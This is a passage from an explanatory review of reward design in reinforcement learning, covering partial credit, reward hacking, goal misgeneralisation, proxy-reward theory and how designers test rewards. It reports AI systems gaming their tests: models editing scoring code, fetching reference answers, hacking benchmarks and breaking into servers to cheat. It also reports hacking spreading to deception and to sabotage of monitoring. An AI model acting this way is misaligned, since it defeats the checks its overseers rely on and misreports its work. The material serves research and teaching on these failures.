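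Zhu and colleagues also tailored the partial credit to each puzzle. For mazes, they multiplied a score for connecting the start to the goal by a score for respecting the walls, so a path through a wall earned little. For FlowFree, they added four terms, with weights of 0.35 for preserving the dots, 0.30 for connected colours, 0.20 for filling the grid and 0.15 for valid paths. A video with no paths could therefore earn 0.35. Without a penalty for drifting from the original model, training sometimes produced implausible images that satisfied parts of the checking program.

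In the document task, the partial reward is the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, if the answer uses each option exactly once. With eight missing paragraphs, a random order is completely correct only once in 40,320 attempts, but on average it places one paragraph correctly and earns 0.125. With two missing paragraphs, the partial reward is the same as a reward for a completely correct order, because the paragraphs are either both right or both wrong. Xiao and colleagues first trained their models on documents with two missing paragraphs, then increased the number to eight.

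This curriculum may have helped the LLaMA model do well with the sparse reward, but it doesn't explain why the Qwen model did so much worse. Xiao and colleagues suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. The Qwen model began with the higher RULER score, so general ability with long texts doesn't predict whether a sparse reward will work.

The database result runs against partial credit. Chen and colleagues' system has two roles, one that selects columns and one that writes a query using them. The sparse reward for column selection was 1 only if the selection exactly matched the set of columns that had most often led to correct queries. The dense reward was

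coverage − 0.5 × noise

Coverage was the largest share of any one successful set that the selection included, and noise was the share of selected columns that were in no successful set.

Suppose some correct queries used columns A and B, and others used A, C and D. Selecting all four columns gives a coverage of 1 and no noise, so it earns the full dense reward, even though this stage is meant to leave out columns the query doesn't need. Selecting only A earns 0.5, even though no successful query so far used A alone. If A and B were the most successful set, both selections would earn 0 under the sparse reward.

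Chen and colleagues suggest that the dense reward encouraged selections that looked reasonable but were incomplete. They also found that updates for column selection were about twice as large as those for query writing through much of training. Both roles share one network, so frequent rewards for one could interfere with learning the other. The failure may therefore depend on this formula and on training the two roles together, so it doesn't show that partial credit is unsuitable for database queries in general.

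GRPO can also magnify small differences in partial credit. If seven wrong answers in a group of eight earn 0 and the eighth, also wrong, earns 0.01, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were the group's only correct answer. A minor flaw in the partial reward can then determine an entire update.

In one experiment, partial credit for code did little to reduce cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared two rewards in a setting where the model could overwrite the function that ran its tests. One reward required the program to pass every test, and the other gave credit for the share of tests passed. Reward hacking became dominant slightly later with partial credit, but the delay was not statistically significant, and by the end of training models cheated almost equally often under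 both rewards.

The dense reward caused a small delay only after the model's first hack, because early hacks had a smaller advantage when honest attempts also earned something. Suppose one program in a group of eight cheats and earns 1. If the other seven earn nothing, the hack's advantage is 2.65. If they earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, it falls to 1.73. The hack still earns more than any honest attempt in the group, so training continues to reinforce it.

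### Rewards for each turn of a tool-using agent

Final rewards give even less guidance when a model works through many turns. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes tasks that often take 10 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens, followed by a single verdict of success or failure. If an agent fails because of one mistake on turn 48 of 50, GRPO lowers the probability of the 47 good turns before it by the same rule it applies to the mistake.

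A designer could reward useful turns directly, but simple versions of this reward have the same flaw as summed step scores. Suppose an agent earns 0.05 for each tool call that runs without an error and 1 for completing the task. Completing the task in eight error-free calls earns 1.4, while making 30 error-free calls without completing it earns 1.5.

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives different turns different credit without a separate judge. It keeps the usual comparison between whole runs and adds a comparison between actions taken from the same state. For example, if five of eight runs reach the same page of an online shop, the method compares what the agent did next in those five runs and how well each went from there. An action that led to better results gets a higher advantage than the alternatives. This works well when runs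 often pass through identical states, as in the simulated household and shopping tasks the researchers used. In open-ended work, two runs may never reach the same state after the first few turns.

Gill and colleagues instead trained a network to predict the result of an unfinished run. The network compares the agent's actions and tool outputs with those from a few earlier runs of the same task whose results are known. On complete runs of new tasks, it ranked a successful run above a failed one 78 to 95 per cent of the time, depending on the benchmark and the model.

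They then used the predictions during GRPO training on simulated customer-service tasks. When the network predicted a result with high confidence, the program stopped the run and gave that result as the final reward. This cut training computation by up to 47.3 per cent, and the agent's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. The agent still received one reward per run. A designer could instead reward each turn by the change in the prediction, as RUDDER does, but the agent might then learn to make its runs resemble successful ones without completing the task.

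## Agents that maximise the reward as written

The agent that rode its bicycle in loops scored highly on the written reward without doing what its designers intended. This behaviour is called *reward hacking*. Other examples are the robots that stood still for a survival bonus, the imitation agents that looped or quit early, and the language models that padded their reasoning. Another common name for it is "specification gaming". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020).

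### Two failures that look like reward hacking

An agent can fail to do what its designer wants because it has not yet found the behaviour that earns the most reward. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm failed to learn the task when it was rewarded only for the finished stack. When it was also rewarded for reaching and grasping the brick, it learned to grasp but got no further, although a finished stack earned four times as much per step as a grasp. The arm's return was low, like that of the agent that paced the corridor, so the failure was in the learning.

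An agent can also learn a different goal that happened to fit the reward during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. In the seven-cell corridor, the goal is always at the right-hand end. An agent that learns "go right" earns 0.729, the same as one that learns "go to the goal", so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. If the designer then swaps the goal and the pit, the agent that learned "go right" walks four steps into the pit for a return of −0.729, when it could have earned 0.9 by walking two steps to the goal. The agent now scores badly on a written reward that still matches what the designer wants.

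| Failure | Return in training | Return after the swap or a similar change | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | high | high if the loophole remains | the reward or the environment |
| Stuck agent | low | low | exploration or learning |
| Different goal | high | low | too little variety in training |

Published accounts don't always distinguish reward hacking from goal misgeneralisation. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) counts a 2018 study of chest X-rays as an example of reward hacking. In that study, John Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia did so partly by identifying which hospital took the scan, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on scans from unfamiliar sources. Their score on the written objective fell along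 with their usefulness, so the case fits goal misgeneralisation better.

### How the reward and the task come apart

The best-known case involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well the boat raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

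The boat could keep collecting reward by circling because the targets reappeared. If a course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds to complete, a boat that circles and hits three targets every six seconds collects about 50 in the same time and can continue. A potential-based reward for position along the course would have given the boat nothing extra for returning to the same place.

Popov and colleagues gave the Lego arm a reward of 0.25 for each step that the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that the arm had to be holding the brick for this to happen. While they were designing the rewards, one agent flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the program measured the brick's height from the wrong point. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that point was the bottom face, which rises when the brick is turned upside down. Flipping the brick is much easier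 to learn than grasping it.

Another of Popov and colleagues' agents held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. With the published reward values, this agent was stuck rather than hacking the reward, since stacking the brick as the designers wanted would have earned more after a short loss. Suppose 50 steps remain and stacking takes five steps without reward. Holding on earns 0.25 per step, for a total of 12.5, while stacking earns 1 per step for the last 45 steps, for a total of 45.

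Krakovna and colleagues' collection includes cases where the fault lay outside the reward formula. In a 2017 experiment, an agent had to grasp an object, and its reward came from a model trained on human feedback. The agent learned to earn reward by hovering its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the person watching from that angle. In a 2019 case, a simulated robot was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting an error in the simulated physics.

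An agent might also interfere with the reward itself, which researchers call *reward tampering*. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) distinguishes changing the reward function from corrupting its inputs. Krakovna and colleagues describe a hypothetical navigation system that nudges people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Its users would be satisfied more often, but only because the system had changed what they wanted.

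### Bugs and creative solutions

The Lego arm's failure can fairly be called an ordinary bug, since someone chose the wrong point on a brick and could correct it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the top face to be above the bottom face, and the brick to line up with the one below. But CoastRunners had no bug, because its scoring worked as its makers intended. Human players understood without being told that they were in a race.

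Krakovna and colleagues reply more broadly that even when a simulator contains a real error, the underlying problem is a false assumption that the agent can exploit, and that designers make many assumptions without noticing. For example, the designers of a program that routes real traffic might assume that the road network's software has no security flaws. Fixing each flaw as it appears works while designers can see the flaw and tolerate the failure that reveals it. It gives less protection when a task is too complex for anyone to check every detail.

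Unexpected solutions can also be welcome. When DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues accept that, for someone testing a learning algorithm, even a loophole is a good sign, because it shows the algorithm can find new ways to reach the stated objective. They place Move 37 and the flipped brick on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them.

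AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, which is what its designers wanted, so winning in a strange way still met their goal. The agent that flipped the brick did not build the stack its designers wanted. Both results were surprising, so novelty is poor evidence of hacking. A better test is whether the designer, on seeing the result, would accept it as the task done. That is hard to judge when the designer had no clear view of how the task should be done, as when a program runs faster by skipping work nobody had thought to require.

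### When one reward can safely stand in for another

Researchers often distinguish the *true reward*, which would express exactly what the designer wants, from the *proxy reward* used in training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy under the proxy could make it worse under the true reward. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

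J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. If no two policies satisfy this condition, the pair is *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may give equal returns to two policies whose returns differ under the other reward, but it never reverses their order.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The table compares two proxies, one that rewards the robot for two of the rooms and one that rewards it only for the attic.

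| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen. The two-room proxy is unhackable, although it gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. Small errors in the weights can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning only the kitchen.

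These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can act at random, the two-room proxy, which was safe, becomes hackable. One policy always cleans only the attic, for a return of 1 under both the true reward and the proxy. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its expected return is 1.9 under the true reward but only 0.9 under the proxy, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

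Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because an expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If a policy can shift its probabilities slightly in any direction, some small shift raises one sum and lowers the other, unless the two sums always rise and fall together.

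The result still holds if the designer rules out bad policies by considering only those that are nearly the best under the proxy, or considers only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes to a policy. But if the set of policies is finite, as with the eight ways to clean or skip three rooms, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently without treating them all as equal. If the designer gradually changes the true reward until the order of two policies reverses, the two must tie just before any reversal, and the reward at that point is unhackable.

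This guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but finding it requires knowing the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its learned reward and the true one are unhackable relative to a set of only two policies, the best one under the learned reward and a reference policy. This helps in deciding whether to replace the reference policy, but it doesn't cover the other policies an agent goes through during training.

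The theorem rules out a useful simplified reward that is safe under unlimited optimisation of any policy, but it does not prove that reward hacking is inevitable. The definition counts any reversed pair, including policies that training would never reach. It is also symmetric, so a proxy fails the test if it leaves out some excellent but improbable behaviour. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They describe their definition as arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

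### What happens as agents become more capable

If hacking depends on which policies training reaches, an agent that searches more widely should hack more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this by constructing nine proxy rewards in four simulated environments. Some gave the wrong weight to a goal, some measured the wrong quantity, and one monitored only part of a road. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

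| Environment | Proxies | True reward fell | Sudden shift in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The designer wanted short journeys, but used the average speed of all the cars as a proxy. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. The invented figures below show how stopping can earn a higher reward. They assume 20 cars, a 1-kilometre journey, and a journey time of 300 seconds for any car that never arrives.

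| | One car merges | The car stays on the slip road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the other 19 cars | 27 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the merging car | 20 m/s | 0 |
| Average speed (the proxy) | 26.7 m/s | 28.5 m/s |
| Average journey time | 38 s | 47 s |

Pan and colleagues call such a change a *phase transition*. The proxy return jumps while the true return drops, and the trend among smaller networks is little help in predicting this. Other kinds of capability besides network size also mattered. In the traffic environment, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true return but left the proxy return roughly constant. In Riverraid, where network size caused no misalignment, longer training on one proxy first raised the true return and then reduced it.

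A designer may not catch a bad proxy by checking that it correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs for each agent they checked and found it was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred. Among the environments they examined, it was negative only in the merging task with average speed as the proxy. The correlation describes only the behaviour in the sampled runs, so it may not hold for a policy that training discovers later.

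The researchers chose the proxies to be faulty, so the five failures out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail. The insulin result also depends on whose interests define the true reward. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as the patient's total cost. At their prices, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin. Many doctors would accept the extra expense for a lower risk, and by that standard the agent did well.

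Riverraid was a counterexample. The proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored higher, so greater skill increased both rewards. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game clock kept running.

Later comparisons of language models also have mixed results. A study by the software company Cursor, cited by Rogero, found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a 2025 test with coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, showed the same trend, except among Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, a 2026 test with long coding tasks, showed less hacking in more capable models. These models differ in training as well as ability, so the comparisons are weaker tests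 than Pan and colleagues' experiments, which varied one factor at a time. Rogero finds more consistent evidence that capable models hack in more sophisticated ways.

### Language models that game their tests

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) contrasts the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of being in a race, with language models, which can often describe what the user wants and still do something else. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's o3 on tasks in software development and AI research. In some runs, the model changed the scoring code or obtained the reference answer instead of solving the problem.

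The rate of reward hacking depended strongly on the task. METR found hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a smaller set of research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that the RE-Bench scoring functions were easier to exploit because models could see them in full, but the tasks may also have been harder. METR probably missed some hacks, since each of its two detection methods overlooked some that the other found.

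METR then asked o3 whether one of its hacking plans followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". METR also added instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. The table gives the share of runs in which the model planned to hack, using the figures Rogero reproduces.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
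| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The differences amount to a few runs and could be chance, but none of the instructions stopped the behaviour. This weakens the idea that models hack rewards only because they misunderstand the task, but doesn't rule it out, because a model might treat an artificial test as a puzzle in which loopholes are allowed. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to cheat, yet METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

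More recent models have hacked more on some tests. Rogero cites a METR report covering February and March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to hack in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one set of coding tasks. Cursor had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark, and it classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix. Such figures depend on what the evaluator counts as hacking, since programmers routinely look up existing solutions at work.

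In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Rogero, they apparently did so to cheat on their assigned tests.

Hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

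| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The same runs can support such different figures because the success rate depends on how the evaluator treats cheats. If ten attempts at a 40-hour task produced three honest successes, four cheats and three honest failures, the success rate would be 30 per cent with cheats counted as failures, 50 per cent with cheats discarded and 70 per cent with cheats counted as successes. The estimated horizon would therefore be below, at or above 40 hours, respectively. Discarding cheats also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which helps explain the very wide interval.

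METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheats as failures could underestimate it, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating. Counting them as successes measures skill at finding loopholes along with skill at the task. METR also says that the wording of the prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

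### Whether agents pursue reward for its own sake

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that training doesn't generally produce *reward optimisers*, although these cases may suggest that trained agents want reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task were eating pizza, for example, a reward optimiser would take the reward and leave the pizza. He argues that rewards strengthen whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action, and those processes need not involve any idea of reward.

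Turner's argument fits the boat. PPO and similar algorithms use the reward only during training, and the finished policy can run without it, so the boat would go on circling even if someone switched off the score. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require an agent that values reward, and designers can't solve the problem just by avoiding such agents. Turner's claim is about what an agent would do in new situations, and an agent with a habit of circling would not go looking for the computer that stores its score.

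In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which learn without predicting the consequences of actions. An agent that plans ahead using predicted rewards pursues those rewards directly. Language models are a further difficulty for the essay's argument because their training text describes graders and rewards, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about how to satisfy a grader.

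The behaviour METR observed in o3 fits either account. METR notes that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations, so any cheating must carry over from training. It could come from habits learned on similar tasks or from a more general tendency to seek high scores. In 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to distinguish these explanations. According to Rogero, they trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, then observed what it did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training progressed. This result from one model is evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's claim, but favouring a grader in a constructed conflict does not show that the model values reward above everything else.

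Rewarding a hack in training can affect a model's behaviour beyond the task where the hack succeeded. Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). According to Rogero, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a model could seem well behaved in a chat and still misbehave as an agent. The wider effects were weaker when the model was told during training that hacking was acceptable. This suggests that the spread depends partly on whether the model learns to hack with permission or against its instructions, though researchers don't yet understand why.

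## How designers write, test and repair rewards

Most designers write a reward without first calculating returns, train an agent on it and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### What trial and error produces

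Booth and colleagues studied reward design with a task called Hungry Thirsty, set on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 on each step. The designer chooses four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger expresses the task exactly.

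The researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards of this form and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did the task. They then changed the discount factor or the step size and ranked the rewards again. The rankings barely agreed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12. With one of the rewards, agents were not hungry for about 94,000 of their 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.8, and for about 13,000 when it was 0.99.

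Switching algorithms had a similar effect. Across 107 rewards that people had written, tau for pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Booth and colleagues call a reward *overfit* if it works with one algorithm or setting and fails with others. A reward tuned on one algorithm gives that algorithm an advantage, which can make research comparisons unfair. But some of the disagreement between discount factors arose because changing γ can change which behaviour is best, so those agents were sometimes learning different tasks.

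In a second study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The intended behaviour was best under 83 per cent of the submitted rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but under only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. Almost everyone added rewards for subgoals or penalties for bad states, although every available algorithm could learn from the exact reward.

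Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and submitted one that suited the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count these 15 cases as overfitting, but they didn't rerun the participants' own algorithms, so some participants may simply have picked the worse reward.

The invalid rewards arose mainly because participants scored each state by how good it seemed. 83 per cent of participants did this, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards accumulate. One participant chose 1 for neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though the order of the scores looks sensible.

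Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. On a lucky trip, the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps until thirst returns, and walks back hungry and thirsty. It earns

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7

In the same 28 steps at the water, it would earn about 28 × 0.3 = 8.4.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and judge the results, and once as a training aid that the designer may tune. Sowerby and Zhou (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, automated the search for a training reward, using linear programming to find one that widens the gap in value between the best action and the alternatives. In their tests, penalising each step led to faster learning than rewarding the goal, and rewards on every state helped only if carefully designed. But they tested with Q-learning, and Booth and colleagues' results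 suggest that a reward that leads to fast learning with one algorithm may lead to slow learning with another.

### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training simulated cars by reinforcement learning. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the others is a warning sign.

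| Problem | Sign of it |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving, without a guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Wrong order | A higher return for a run that people agree is worse |
| Wrong attitude to risk | A gamble scores well at a crash rate that people would reject |
| Loophole | A trained agent misbehaves in a way that raises its return |
| Missing outcome | Something people care about has no effect on the reward |
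| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward to improve an agent's results |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits the reward, discount factor, endings or step length |

At least 13 of the publications used shaping. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues examined ten publications more closely. Eight used shaping, and none of these separated it from the reward that defined the task.

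For nine of the ten reward functions, the researchers could estimate the return for staying parked and the return for driving well but crashing halfway to the destination. Seven of the nine, including one written for a racing video game, gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked. The reward function from CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted about 2 points for a crash. On a 1-kilometre route, a successful trip earned about 1,003 points, crashing halfway earned 501, and staying parked earned 0.

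The remaining two rewards put the outcomes in the right order, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each one accepted. One came from a 2018 study by David Isele and colleagues, in which a car had to cross a junction. It gave −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for reaching the other side. Suppose a crossing takes 4 seconds and a parked car runs out of time after 20. Without discounting, the returns are

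success: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8

crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1

staying parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving and staying parked have the same return when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. A car with a higher success rate earns more by driving. Each crossing is about 20 metres, so driving earns more even if the car crashes every 110 metres. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the break-even point rises only to 6.7 successes per crash.

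The other reward broke even at about 1 kilometre per collision. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash only once every 2,000 kilometres. For Isele and colleagues' reward to break even at that distance, its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10. The estimates depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but changing these wouldn't close such a large gap.

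If the collision penalty is too high, a car that can't yet drive well learns to stay parked and gets no practice, like the walking robots that stood still. A designer might defend the low penalty for this reason. Knox and colleagues argue that the reward defining the task shouldn't depend on how skilled the agent is. The designer can instead start training with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves, or begin with a policy that can already drive.

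Choosing what to measure is also difficult. If the reward includes the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway scores the same on that term, on average, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most passengers would prefer the second. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms share a unit. Governments already do this for small risks of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one statistical death at $11.6 million.

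### A comparison any designer can run

For most tasks, a designer can check a reward by listing the intended behaviour and every shortcut that seems possible, then calculating the return of each. If a shortcut has a higher return than the intended behaviour, the reward is wrong. If the intended behaviour has the highest return but the agent doesn't learn it, the problem is in the exploration or the learning algorithm.

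Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel 40 metres down a corridor and covers 1 metre per step at full speed. The first reward gives 10 for delivery, 0.5 for each metre of movement towards the destination, −0.1 per step and −5 for a collision. The episode ends on delivery, on a collision or after 200 steps, and there is no discounting. At full speed, the robot crashes halfway on one trip in a hundred. The table lists the behaviours from best to worst in the designer's opinion.

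| Behaviour | First reward | With −0.5 per metre moved away | With a collision penalty of 500 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at half speed, without crashing | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Deliver at full speed | 25.8 | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Go back and forth, then deliver on the last step | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay parked | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Go back and forth until time runs out | 30 | −20 | −20 |
| Crash on the first step | −5.1 | −5.1 | −500.1 |

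Under the first reward, the robot gets the highest return by going back and forth for 160 steps and then delivering the parcel. It makes 120 metres of rewarded progress, for a return of 60 + 10 − 20 = 50. Penalizing movement away from the destination removes the gain from going back and forth, but the robot still gets a higher return by driving fast than by driving safely, and by crashing immediately than by staying parked. The larger collision penalty corrects both problems. With discounting, potential-based shaping should replace the penalty for moving away.

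If a robot trained on the third reward stayed parked, its return of −20 would be far below the 22 available for careful delivery. The designer should then keep the reward unchanged and check how often an untrained robot reaches the destination, as Vasan and colleagues did. If it almost never does, the problem is probably exploration.

The comparison covers only the shortcuts the designer thinks of, so after training the designer should also calculate the return of the agent's behaviour. If it is higher than the return of the intended behaviour, the agent has found a shortcut the designer missed. For smaller faults, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run, removing the bad behaviour with as few changes as possible, and checking whether the return falls. These calculations have to use the same discount factor and rules for ending an episode as training. When a task is too complex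 to work out the returns by hand, a simple scripted controller can perform each behaviour in the simulator.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks pairs of runs, and a program checks whether the reward ranks them the same way:

score = (P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

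P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that are equal under the reward but not to the person, and Y is the reverse. The score runs from −1 to 1. The six behaviours in the table form 15 pairs. The first reward agrees with the designer on eight and disagrees on seven, so it scores 0.07. The second scores 0.55 and the third 0.97.

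*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study in which 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights in the reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. For pairs of recorded runs, all of them saw each run's return and which run an expert preferred. Six also saw the alignment score. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per cent for agents trained on the other five people's rewards. The researchers report a statistically significant difference, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Tuning was still slow with the score, taking an average of 44 adjustments to the weights, compared with 50 without it.

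### Language models that write rewards

A language model can take over the trial and error. The best-known system of this kind is Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works in a loop:

1. A language model reads the task description and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions as programs.
2. A standard algorithm trains an agent on each one.
3. A separate measure of success, called the *fitness measure*, scores the trained agents.
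4. The language model receives the best reward and its training record, and writes new versions.

Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, but Booth and colleagues' results suggest that human-written rewards can be a low standard. Training an agent for every candidate reward also takes a lot of computation, as Vasan and colleagues point out.

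Someone still has to write the fitness measure, so part of the design problem shifts from the reward to that measure. Suppose the delivery robot's fitness measure is the share of parcels delivered. One reward trains a robot that delivers 96 per cent and crashes on the rest. Another trains a robot that delivers 94 per cent and safely returns to base with the rest. The search keeps the first reward because the fitness measure doesn't count crashes.

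A fitness measure is easier to write than a reward in one respect, because it only has to score success at the end of a run, not guide an untrained agent. But the search tries many rewards and keeps whichever scores highest, so it is likely to exploit any flaw in the measure. The search can also overfit the reward to the training algorithm. Booth and colleagues suggest searching for the reward and the algorithm's settings together, whereas most automated methods set the reward first.

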